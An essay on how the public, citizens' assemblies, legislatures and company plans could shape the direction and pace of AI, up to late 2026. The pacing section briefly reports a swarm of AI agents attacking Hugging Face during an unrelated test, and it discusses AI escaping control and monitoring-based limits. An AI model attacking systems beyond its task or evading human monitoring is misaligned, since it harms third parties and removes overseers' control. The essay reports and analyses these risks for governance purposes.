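Anthropic's later consultations reached far more people than its 2023 experiment, but didn't ask them to write or choose rules. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked each person what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. It adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

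The most common main hope, named by about 19% of participants, was to do better and more meaningful work. Participants could name several worries, and about 27% mentioned AI being unreliable, 22% jobs and the economy, 15% poor governance and 7% threats to human survival. 67% viewed AI positively overall. All participants were Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using, and the interview asked about their hopes before their fears, so they were probably more positive about AI than the public.

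Anthropic said the interviews would inform how it builds Claude and announced further research, including a study of Claude's effects on people's well-being. It didn't name any rule it changed because of the interviews. They may still have influenced its staff, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how much.

Anthropic (2026) also polled 51,993 Americans through YouGov in November and December 2025, including people who don't use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the poll. Independent experts had the highest figure, 43%, and the federal government had 20%.

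When Anthropic asked what would ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents chose legal liability for AI companies as one of their top three answers, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing AI development for safety. Anthropic linked the results to its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and a government power to block dangerous models. These proposals fit what many respondents wanted, but that doesn't show that the poll led to them.

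### What reached the companies' main rulebooks

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Earlier versions were lists of principles, so Anthropic could add one from the public, as it did with disability rights. The new constitution is a long essay, written mostly by Anthropic's staff, that explains what character and values the company wants Claude to have and why. Anthropic said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it didn't describe any public vote or survey on the text. The 2023 experiment may have influenced the people who wrote the new constitution, but Anthropic hasn't shown that public input shaped it.

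OpenAI has reported more public influence on its Model Spec. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes made that February. More changes followed the survey published in August. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the regular reasons for updates, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from different departments approve the final text.

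In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, such as honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are now smarter and take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in both philosophy and practice, so some of the wording that the public influenced may well have survived. But there is no sign that the public chose the five values.

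According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries for its models, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. People who lose their jobs to ChatGPT but don't use it have no authority under this arrangement.

### Input and control

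The public has therefore influenced some details of how chatbots behave. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, this is input rather than control.

The companies kept most of the power to set the agenda. OpenAI chose the subject of its grants and most of the questions, and its staff later decided which of the public's preferences to turn into rules. Anthropic selected one principle from its experiment for Claude 3. The companies also decide whether to consult people again, and participants can't appeal if a company ignores them. Almost all of these exercises are at or near L1, the lowest form of input on the Democracy Levels scale.

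None of the exercises directly asked whether anyone should build AGI, and only Anthropic's poll came close to asking how fast.

| Exercise | Participants | Main subject | Closest question to whether or how fast to build AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 required per team | Model behaviour | None on OpenAI's list, but Recursive Public participants raised AGI themselves |
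| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,094 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | None |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Chatbots | None |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which responses people prefer | None |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 Americans and Indians | AI agents | How companies should develop agents |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and worries | Whether AI could develop in ways that go against people's values |
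| Anthropic's poll, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Attitudes to AI | Slowing AI development, as one of several options |

Anthropic asked poll respondents for their top three measures, and 27% chose slowing down. Many others who would support a slowdown may have chosen liability or independent oversight instead, so this figure can't be compared directly with the majorities who want slower development in other polls.

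The sums involved also support Lazar and Pascal's warning about investors' money. OpenAI's grants cost $1 million in total, and earlier in 2023 Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest about $10 billion in the company, 10,000 times as much. Investors expect a return, which OpenAI hopes to earn by building more capable models. If participants in a consultation asked OpenAI to stop building them, agreeing would threaten the whole investment, whereas agreeing to give more neutral answers about politicians would cost very little.

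Money isn't the only factor in these decisions, since OpenAI gave up possible revenue when it refused tailored political content and delayed erotica. But neither decision affected its main business. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

### Whether company boards can represent the public

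If consultations can't control a company, its board of directors might do so on the public's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

The public can't enforce that duty, though. Only shareholders can sue, so a translator who thought OpenAI's directors had ignored her interests could not. The shareholders who sue generally need to own, between them, at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

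Both companies have added further protections. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements may well make directors more careful, but the public doesn't elect either body. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. That supports Lazar and Pascal's suspicion that investors can get their way whatever a company's structure.

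A board can act in people's interests, but it represents them democratically only if they can also choose or remove its members. Companies could add directors elected by the public or drawn from it by lot. In large German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Even there, the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, breaks ties. One or two public directors at OpenAI could ask useful questions and see confidential information, but the other directors could outvote them.

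Elected officials have had more effect on OpenAI's structure than its consultations have. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control over its business in May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal power over the change.

### The companies' best reply

The companies can reply that they never offered these exercises as a replacement for democracy. In its call for proposals, OpenAI described them as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments" and warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to look democratic. A survey about chatbots doesn't stop governments from passing laws about AGI.

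Companies also have to choose a default behaviour for every model they release. A parliament is unlikely to decide how ChatGPT should discuss a politician, and many people would object if it tried, because this would give the government power over political speech. If somebody at OpenAI has to decide, it is better for them to know what people in Kenya and Chile think than to guess.

Consultations can also reach people who have no vote in the relevant elections. Kenyans can't vote for the American legislators who could regulate OpenAI, but some took part in its survey. Companies also have a reason to keep a veto, since participants may miss some dangers and the company may be legally responsible if the participants' decision hurts someone.

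This is a convincing defence of asking the public about defaults, but a much weaker defence of leaving the public out of decisions about whether and how fast to build AGI. Those decisions affect people who never use the product, and users can't change them as they can a default.

The need for a veto also doesn't explain why the companies haven't asked the public whether to train more powerful models, because they could ask and still be free to ignore the answer, as they are now. Anthropic plans to repeat its poll regularly and could add a question about whether it should train a more powerful model next year. OpenAI could put the same question to a deliberative forum and publish the answer along with its reasons for following or rejecting it.

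## Proposals for citizens' assemblies on the direction and pace of AI

Developers choose the questions in their own consultations and can ignore the answers. Some political theorists instead propose that citizens chosen by lottery set the direction of AI, and perhaps its pace. Their proposals range from a council of 100 Americans to a worldwide process that would begin with hundreds of millions of chatbot users. The best evidence on how such assemblies work in practice comes from those held on other subjects, especially France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020.

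### Why choose people by lottery

Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemNext, an organisation that promotes new forms of democracy, told the podcast Denizen that choosing people at random removes many of the incentives that come with elections. Assembly members can't stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to pay for and less reason to please lobbyists. A nurse chosen by lottery could vote to slow AI development and then go back to nursing, while a senator who voted the same way might face an opponent funded by AI companies.

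AI companies have a financial interest in the direction and pace of AI, and experts have no special right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) complain that both groups forget the public. When Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency to regulate AI, neither mentioned ordinary citizens. Landemore and colleagues expect randomly selected citizens to bring a wider range of experience and make recommendations the population is more likely to accept.

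Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, thinks Americans have such a low opinion of Congress that many would reflexively challenge whatever it decided about AI's values. He may be right, but they might not trust an assembly of 100 strangers any more than they trust Congress, and legislators at least have a mandate from voters.

Independence from voters also makes an assembly less accountable. Voters can remove a senator who makes a bad decision, but assembly members have already left their positions. Lobbyists can still try to influence the experts who brief the members, even if they have nothing to offer the members themselves. These are good reasons to let an elected body make the final decision, but that body can then ignore the assembly.

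### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore has helped run a French citizens' convention, and she advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants. Her August 2026 plan begins with the quickest method of asking people about AI and adds slower, more representative methods if time allows.

| Tier | Who takes part | Time | Result | What the next tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot consultation | Users of the big AI platforms, perhaps hundreds of millions | Months | A short interim draft of what people want AI to do and never do | Discussion between people |
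| 2. Online deliberation | People around the world, talking live with AI facilitators | Longer, with no set date | A fuller text, with reasons that people have tested | Local roots and official backing |
| 3. Citizens' assemblies | Citizens of every country, then a global assembly | Several years | A text that ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier ones | |

In the first tier, chatbots would ask people what, "if anything", they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would then combine the answers into a draft. The words "if anything" leave room for the answer that nobody should build AGI, unlike OpenAI's list of questions for its grants. Landemore would also break the results down by region. She expects Western participants to stress personal privacy, for example, and many Africans and Indians to care more about development and about control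 of their own countries' data.

Landemore wants the draft to be "broadly endorsed" but doesn't explain how people would endorse it. The participants would also be unrepresentative. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, about one person in eight. Even if all of them answered, the draft would leave out most of the world's poor and anyone who avoids chatbots on principle.

The second tier would let participants answer one another. A chatbot can ask a lorry driver why he opposes self-driving lorries, but he might learn more from someone whose child was hit by a tired driver. Landemore models this tier on a forum that Meta ran in 2022 on harassment in virtual reality, where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups. The forum shows that a company can organise such a discussion, although on a much narrower subject. Landemore doesn't specify how organisers would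 pick the participants. If they relied on volunteers, the second tier would overrepresent keen users, as the first does.

The third tier needs governments, because only they can provide official standing, public money and a commitment to act. Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and pass the results to a global assembly convened by the United Nations. In 2023 Landemore and colleagues wanted the UN to commission the whole process. The global assembly would have written a universal bill of rights for AI, which local assemblies would have turned into policies. Landemore now wants AI companies to start the process, to save time.

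If a global assembly had 100 members chosen in proportion to national population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and four American. That is fair to the people AGI would affect, but the American government might be reluctant to slow down its own companies on the assembly's advice. Some Chinese members might also not feel free to contradict their government.

A month later, Landemore addressed the pace of AI directly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Audrey Tang. The paper proposes a global assembly independent of companies and governments, which could also act as a witness that rival developers trust.

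The plan is weakest if AGI arrives soon, because the world would have only the first draft. Landemore defends even an unrepresentative draft by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this. The comparison is less reassuring than she suggests, because American women didn't win a national right to vote until 1920, 131 years after the constitution took effect. They could still win it because the constitution could be amended, but people might not be able to undo AGI.

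### Binding without a court

Landemore thinks the final text would bind in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, though she doesn't expect any court to enforce it. Governments would appeal to it, campaigners would quote it, and anyone who flouted it would lose some of their reputation. Countries that refused to take part could also be shut out of joint safety research and favourable deals for chips or computing power.

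The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The two main treaties that turned its principles into binding law came into force only in 1976. Landemore herself expects an AI text to gain weight "over decades", but the plan is designed for a world in which companies may build AGI within a few years. The text might become authoritative long after that.

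Shutting countries out of chip deals would have a quicker effect, but other countries could hardly do this to the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. The threat would work better against smaller countries, which have less influence on the pace of AI. The Declaration also had government support from the start. An assembly's text could gain similar support if the General Assembly adopted it, but governments might rewrite it first.

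Landemore concedes that many countries that endorsed the Declaration violate it daily. She argues that even a weak norm gives countries something to coordinate around, which they now lack. This is a reasonable defence of writing the text. If the global assembly declared that nobody may build superintelligence without public consent, campaigners could quote the declaration to every parliament, and a parliament could turn it into law.

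### A council with federal contracts behind it

Frazier would give citizens more immediate influence through government purchasing. He proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans, chosen at random to be representative, who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would select three AI constitutions, similar in purpose to the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. To win a federal contract that required one of these constitutions, a company would have to train its models on that constitution.

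The council would choose among constitutions submitted by AI companies, universities, non-profits, or any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the submissions for gaps and dangers and test models trained on them. It could also call the council back if AI changed so much that a constitution no longer worked.

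This would give citizens more power than any of the company consultations did. It would come close to L4 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, because the council would meet on a fixed schedule and make the choice itself. Companies could still decline federal contracts, although Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard.

The council's power would be narrow, however. A company could submit its own constitution, and if the council included it among the three, the company would not have to change anything. The council would also decide only how models behave, not whether or how fast companies build them. A constitution might forbid a model from helping to design a more powerful successor, but Frazier would let companies train other models to different standards, so a developer could use one of those for its own research.

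### Options for a global assembly

Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* describes five ways of involving citizens worldwide. They could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, sit in an independent global assembly, or join separate dialogues around the world. Organisers could also use technology to collect and combine views on a large scale, or add AI to the agenda of existing deliberations. Landemore's plan combines several of these, starting with technology and ending with a global assembly.

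The options trade an assembly's freedom to set its agenda against its influence. Citizens who review a summit have an obvious audience, but governments have already chosen the subjects. An independent assembly could ask whether anyone should build AGI, but no government would have to listen. Adding AI to the agenda of an existing process would probably be cheapest. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in September 2024, which could take up AI.

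The Citizens' Track campaign launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026). According to Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign wants leaders to create "docking points", places in international talks where officials would consider the conclusions of citizens' deliberations. It also asks funders to support both local assemblies and the organisations that would connect them to those talks. By September, the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use to run its own assembly.

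The UN event drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. One of the summary's recurring themes was "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means including companies, experts and campaign groups rather than people chosen by lottery. Even if the campaign gets its docking points, officials would have to consider citizens' views but could still reject them.

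### Local and state deliberation

Some supporters of assemblies doubt that a global one should come first. In a paper for DemNext, Chwalisz and Stefaan Verhulst argue for local and regional engagement, where deliberation can more easily lead to action.

According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, Snohomish County in Washington state held a citizens' assembly on how its government should use AI. The 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and discussed subjects including biased software and the environmental effects of data centres. They worked for more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can act on these because they concern its own services, but it has no power over what companies such as OpenAI build.

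California does have such power, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The state's Office of Data and Innovation hosts Engaged California, an online platform that uses AI to support public deliberation. Gardels reports in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Californians are using it to discuss how AI will affect work and society. He compares it to Landemore's second tier, with the important difference that a state runs it instead of an AI company.

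Engaged California shows that a government can host this kind of deliberation itself. Gardels gives no results, so the program isn't yet evidence that participants' answers change anything. It also covers AI's effects rather than whether companies should build AGI, although participants who expect to lose their jobs might well raise that question.

Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who helped design Engaged California, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Gardels takes this as a good sign and quotes Cuéllar saying that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". Cuéllar may bring a belief in public deliberation to Anthropic, but his move also shows how few people work on both AI and deliberation. An assembly that needs independent advisers may struggle to find any who haven't worked for an AI developer.

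### Which decisions suit an assembly

Even a well-run assembly would be the wrong body for some decisions. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks and argues that assemblies are suited to two, can help with a third, and should leave the fourth to specialists.

Assemblies are best at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuit of those values. Such decisions take time and varied experience, and seldom depend on diagnosing an urgent fault. Whether to build AGI is largely a decision of this kind.

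Diagnosing a technical incident needs different people. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, somebody would have to find out within hours how it got in and whether it was still there, which an assembly that meets one weekend a month couldn't do. Xiyue adds that giving assembly members the technical details might help others repeat the attack.

Emergencies need fast decisions, but officials who act without limits may abuse their power. Xiyue proposes that a citizens' assembly set the limits beforehand, so that officials can act immediately within them. The assembly might decide, for example, that officials can shut down a data centre for up to 72 hours if an AI system escapes its developer's control, but need a judge's approval to extend the order.

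Finally, an assembly could review afterwards whether officials and companies had acted within those limits. But a company would want to withhold the technical details that make incidents dangerous to discuss, so members might have to rely on investigators with access to those details.

Pacing involves more than one of these tasks. An assembly could decide that AI capabilities should grow no faster than researchers can test them for dangers. Experts would then choose how to measure capabilities, and a lenient measure would let developers continue as before while technically obeying the rule. The assembly could guard against this by meeting again a year later to check whether development had slowed.

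Xiyue gives the French climate convention as an example of an assembly applying values to a goal, but its members also worked out detailed measures, down to the speed limit on motorways, to meet an emissions target the government had already set. With enough time and expert help, lay people can evidently write policy as well as state principles. But detailed policies are also easier for a government to weaken.

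### What became of the French proposals

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention on Climate in April 2019, after months of protests by the Yellow Vest movement against a fuel tax. The organisers used 250,000 random phone numbers to recruit 150 citizens who resembled the population in age, sex, education and other traits. The citizens had to find a socially fair way to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from their 1990 level. Over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, they approved 149 proposals.

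The prime minister had promised to pass on the members' proposals unfiltered. Macron accepted 146 of them but refused to lower the speed limit, put the environment in the preamble to the constitution, or levy a 4% tax on dividends. He said the tax would make France less competitive.

The bill that followed was much weaker. For example, the members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the bill lowered the limit to two and a half. By one estimate, it contained only 40% of the proposals. By the time members met again in February 2021 to grade the response, Macron had told his critics that a text wasn't the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it. Many members gave the response a failing mark.

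*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes parallel juries chosen by lottery to oversee AGI, says more than 60% of the proposals have now been implemented. Both figures may be right, since the lower one covers a single bill and the higher one covers policy as a whole several years later. The share also depends on whether a weakened measure, such as the ban on flights, counts as implemented.

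Even 40% of the 149 proposals would be about 60 measures, a considerable influence for 150 people. Macron also had a point, since voters had elected him and the parliament but not the convention. His mistake was to promise more than he would deliver. A government could avoid this by announcing beforehand on what grounds it might reject a proposal, which would raise the process from L1 to L2 on the Democracy Levels scale. It could also promise a referendum, like the one Ireland held on abortion. The French members considered a referendum but chose to send their proposals to parliament.

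An assembly that wanted to slow AI development should expect at least as much resistance. Macron rejected a modest tax on dividends to protect competitiveness, and governments already give the same reason for not restraining AI companies.

### One-off assemblies and lasting groups

Some political scientists object that assemblies bypass the organisations that democratic politics depends on. People usually form their political views in groups with shared interests, such as unions, churches and parties. These groups expect to deal with one another for years and may win next time, so they have a reason to compromise and to accept defeat. An assembly dissolves after it reports, and may leave nobody to defend its recommendations.

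The Minnesota coalition ISAIAH is an example of what lasting groups can do. It includes churches, Islamic centres, rural groups and childcare centres, and in 2023 it helped to win a large package of social legislation even though its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate. The previous year, its members had disagreed bitterly when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. They stayed together because their leaders had spent years meeting regularly and learning to bargain, experience that a group of strangers chosen by lottery would not have had.

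This is a strong objection to replacing parties and movements with assemblies, but few supporters of assemblies on AI propose that. The critics accept that assemblies can supplement ordinary politics, and some of the French members founded a campaign group, Les 150, to fight for their proposals. An assembly could also show whether randomly chosen people come to oppose superintelligence after hearing both sides. A campaign group can't show this, because it attracts people who already agree with it.

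Long-running groups can also be slow to settle disputes. In the United States, doctors, patients and donors' families took a decade to agree on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Most of them could accept the compromise, but a decade would be too long if developers are even roughly right about when AGI will arrive.

### AI summaries and company platforms

Landemore's first tier would rely on AI models to summarise what people want, but those models' answers favour certain values. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models' answers were more secular or individualistic than those of any society surveyed, and the models tended to compress the differences between people's moral views. A model might summarise a dispute over women's rights and religious tradition as a general wish for respect, which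 both sides could accept only because it doesn't address what they disagree about.

Separate results for each region would help, but people within a region also disagree. Landemore also suggests having several models debate the draft, so that outsiders can examine a record of their disagreements. That would expose some distortions, but not those that all the models share.

A better check is to ask people whether they recognise their own views in the summary. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Frazier mentions as a promising tool, works roughly this way. Participants write their opinions, and the model drafts several statements for the group. Participants then rank and criticise the drafts, and the model revises the most popular one. This still favours wording that most people like, so organisers would also need to publish minority views, as citizens' assemblies often do.

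The companies' control of the process may be harder to correct. In Landemore's first tier, they would own both the platforms and the models that wrote the draft, and they would have an interest in a draft that included requests for helpful, well-behaved AI but left out any demand to stop. Even if no one falsified anything, a chatbot could skew the draft by asking more follow-up questions about hopes than about fears, or by treating "never build it" as too vague to include.

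Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that a process begun by companies doesn't end up under their control. Later tiers could rewrite the first draft, although people tend to work from the text they are given. It would be safer to take control of the first tier away from the companies. An independent body could write the questions, publish the anonymised answers, and give the same answers to rival models to see whether they produce similar drafts.

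Weinberg (2026), writing for the think tank Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. Before a consultation began, they would need to hire people who can test the models and check the summaries, and that alone could take much of the few months that Landemore allows for her first draft.

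## What legislatures, elections and public investment can decide

If a citizens' assembly recommends that companies slow down, only a government can make them do it. Legislatures can question company executives under oath and license, tax or ban an activity, and voters can remove legislators who make bad decisions. People who share Himmelreich's doubts about new public forums think elected institutions should decide what happens with AI.

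Congress could answer Lazar and Pascal's question of whether to build AGI, at least for companies in the United States. So far, American legislators have mostly considered the narrower question of how carefully companies build their models.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is about what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in five minutes.

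The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

These laws mainly require safety paperwork. A company can obey all three and still build AGI, as long as it describes its precautions, takes them and reports what goes wrong. The paperwork has some value, because an auditor may discover that a developer is ignoring its own framework, and legislators can use the incident reports to write better laws. But none of the laws allows an official to refuse permission for a model.

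New York came closer to doing so. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even the original bill would not have forbidden training such a model.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model in Europe or withdraw it from sale there. Europeans can use these powers to keep a dangerous product out of their market, but not to stop an American company from building AGI in the United States.

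### Bills and blueprints in Congress

A bill before Congress, proposed in September 2025 by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have developers of advanced AI take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their systems. The bill would also require the Department of Energy to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. This concerns the direction of AI as well as its safety, although the department would only write proposals for Congress to consider.

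OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan calls for Congress to turn the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law, then stop states from making their own. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. CAISI would have to test the most capable models, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

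The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI described its plan's limits on states in far more detail than the tests, the danger thresholds or the organisations that would do the assessing. If Congress passed the plan in that form, states could lose their powers well before the federal system worked.

Eight days after OpenAI made its own proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government require testing modelled on aviation safety and have the power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. States could keep their existing rules unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal.

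Anthropic privately circulated a weaker bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

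Under any of these proposals, a developer whose model passed the tests could go ahead even if the public didn't want the model to exist. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace AI development. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then.

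Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that had nothing to do with the platform. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

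His plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so they could inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because of legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

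Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he welcomed the time it would give for public deliberation. That much time would be useful, since Ireland's public decision on abortion took about two years. But the public has no part in any of the three steps, so the extra time would help it decide about AGI only if somebody organised the deliberation and a government agreed to act on the result.

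On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
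- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the industry.

For the last of these, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers to have a qualified agency block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. A company could then move faster by making its models safer, which it could not do under a cap on computing power. Parekh thinks this rule and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even when no disaster was imminent.

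| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Before Congress | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing |
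| OpenAI's June plan | Proposal | None |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | Draft under revision | Only if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | An agency can block release, internal use or training |

Amodei's outline would therefore give government more say over the direction of AGI than the others would. But the agency could refuse a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A controllable machine that could do most people's jobs might well pass unless "risk" included harms such as mass unemployment. Congress could change this by requiring companies to get its approval before crossing a set threshold. That would come close to the public authorisation that Lazar and Pascal want.

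Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

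*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both judgements may be right. Six weeks could cost Anthropic its lead but barely change when the first dangerous model appears, because its rivals keep working. This is a good argument for a law that binds all the companies.

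Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Liability can make companies more careful, but courts could not award damages after a disaster that left society unable to hold trials.

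### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

Under one proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before going beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

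*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind this, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Lazar and Pascal have a similar fear about AGI that does exactly what people ask. They conclude that democracies may be better off without it, while OpenAI proposes to keep building more capable AI within limits.

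OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in two and the following word one in eight, the geometric mean of the two is one in four and the perplexity is 4. That is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity unless they proved their safeguards.

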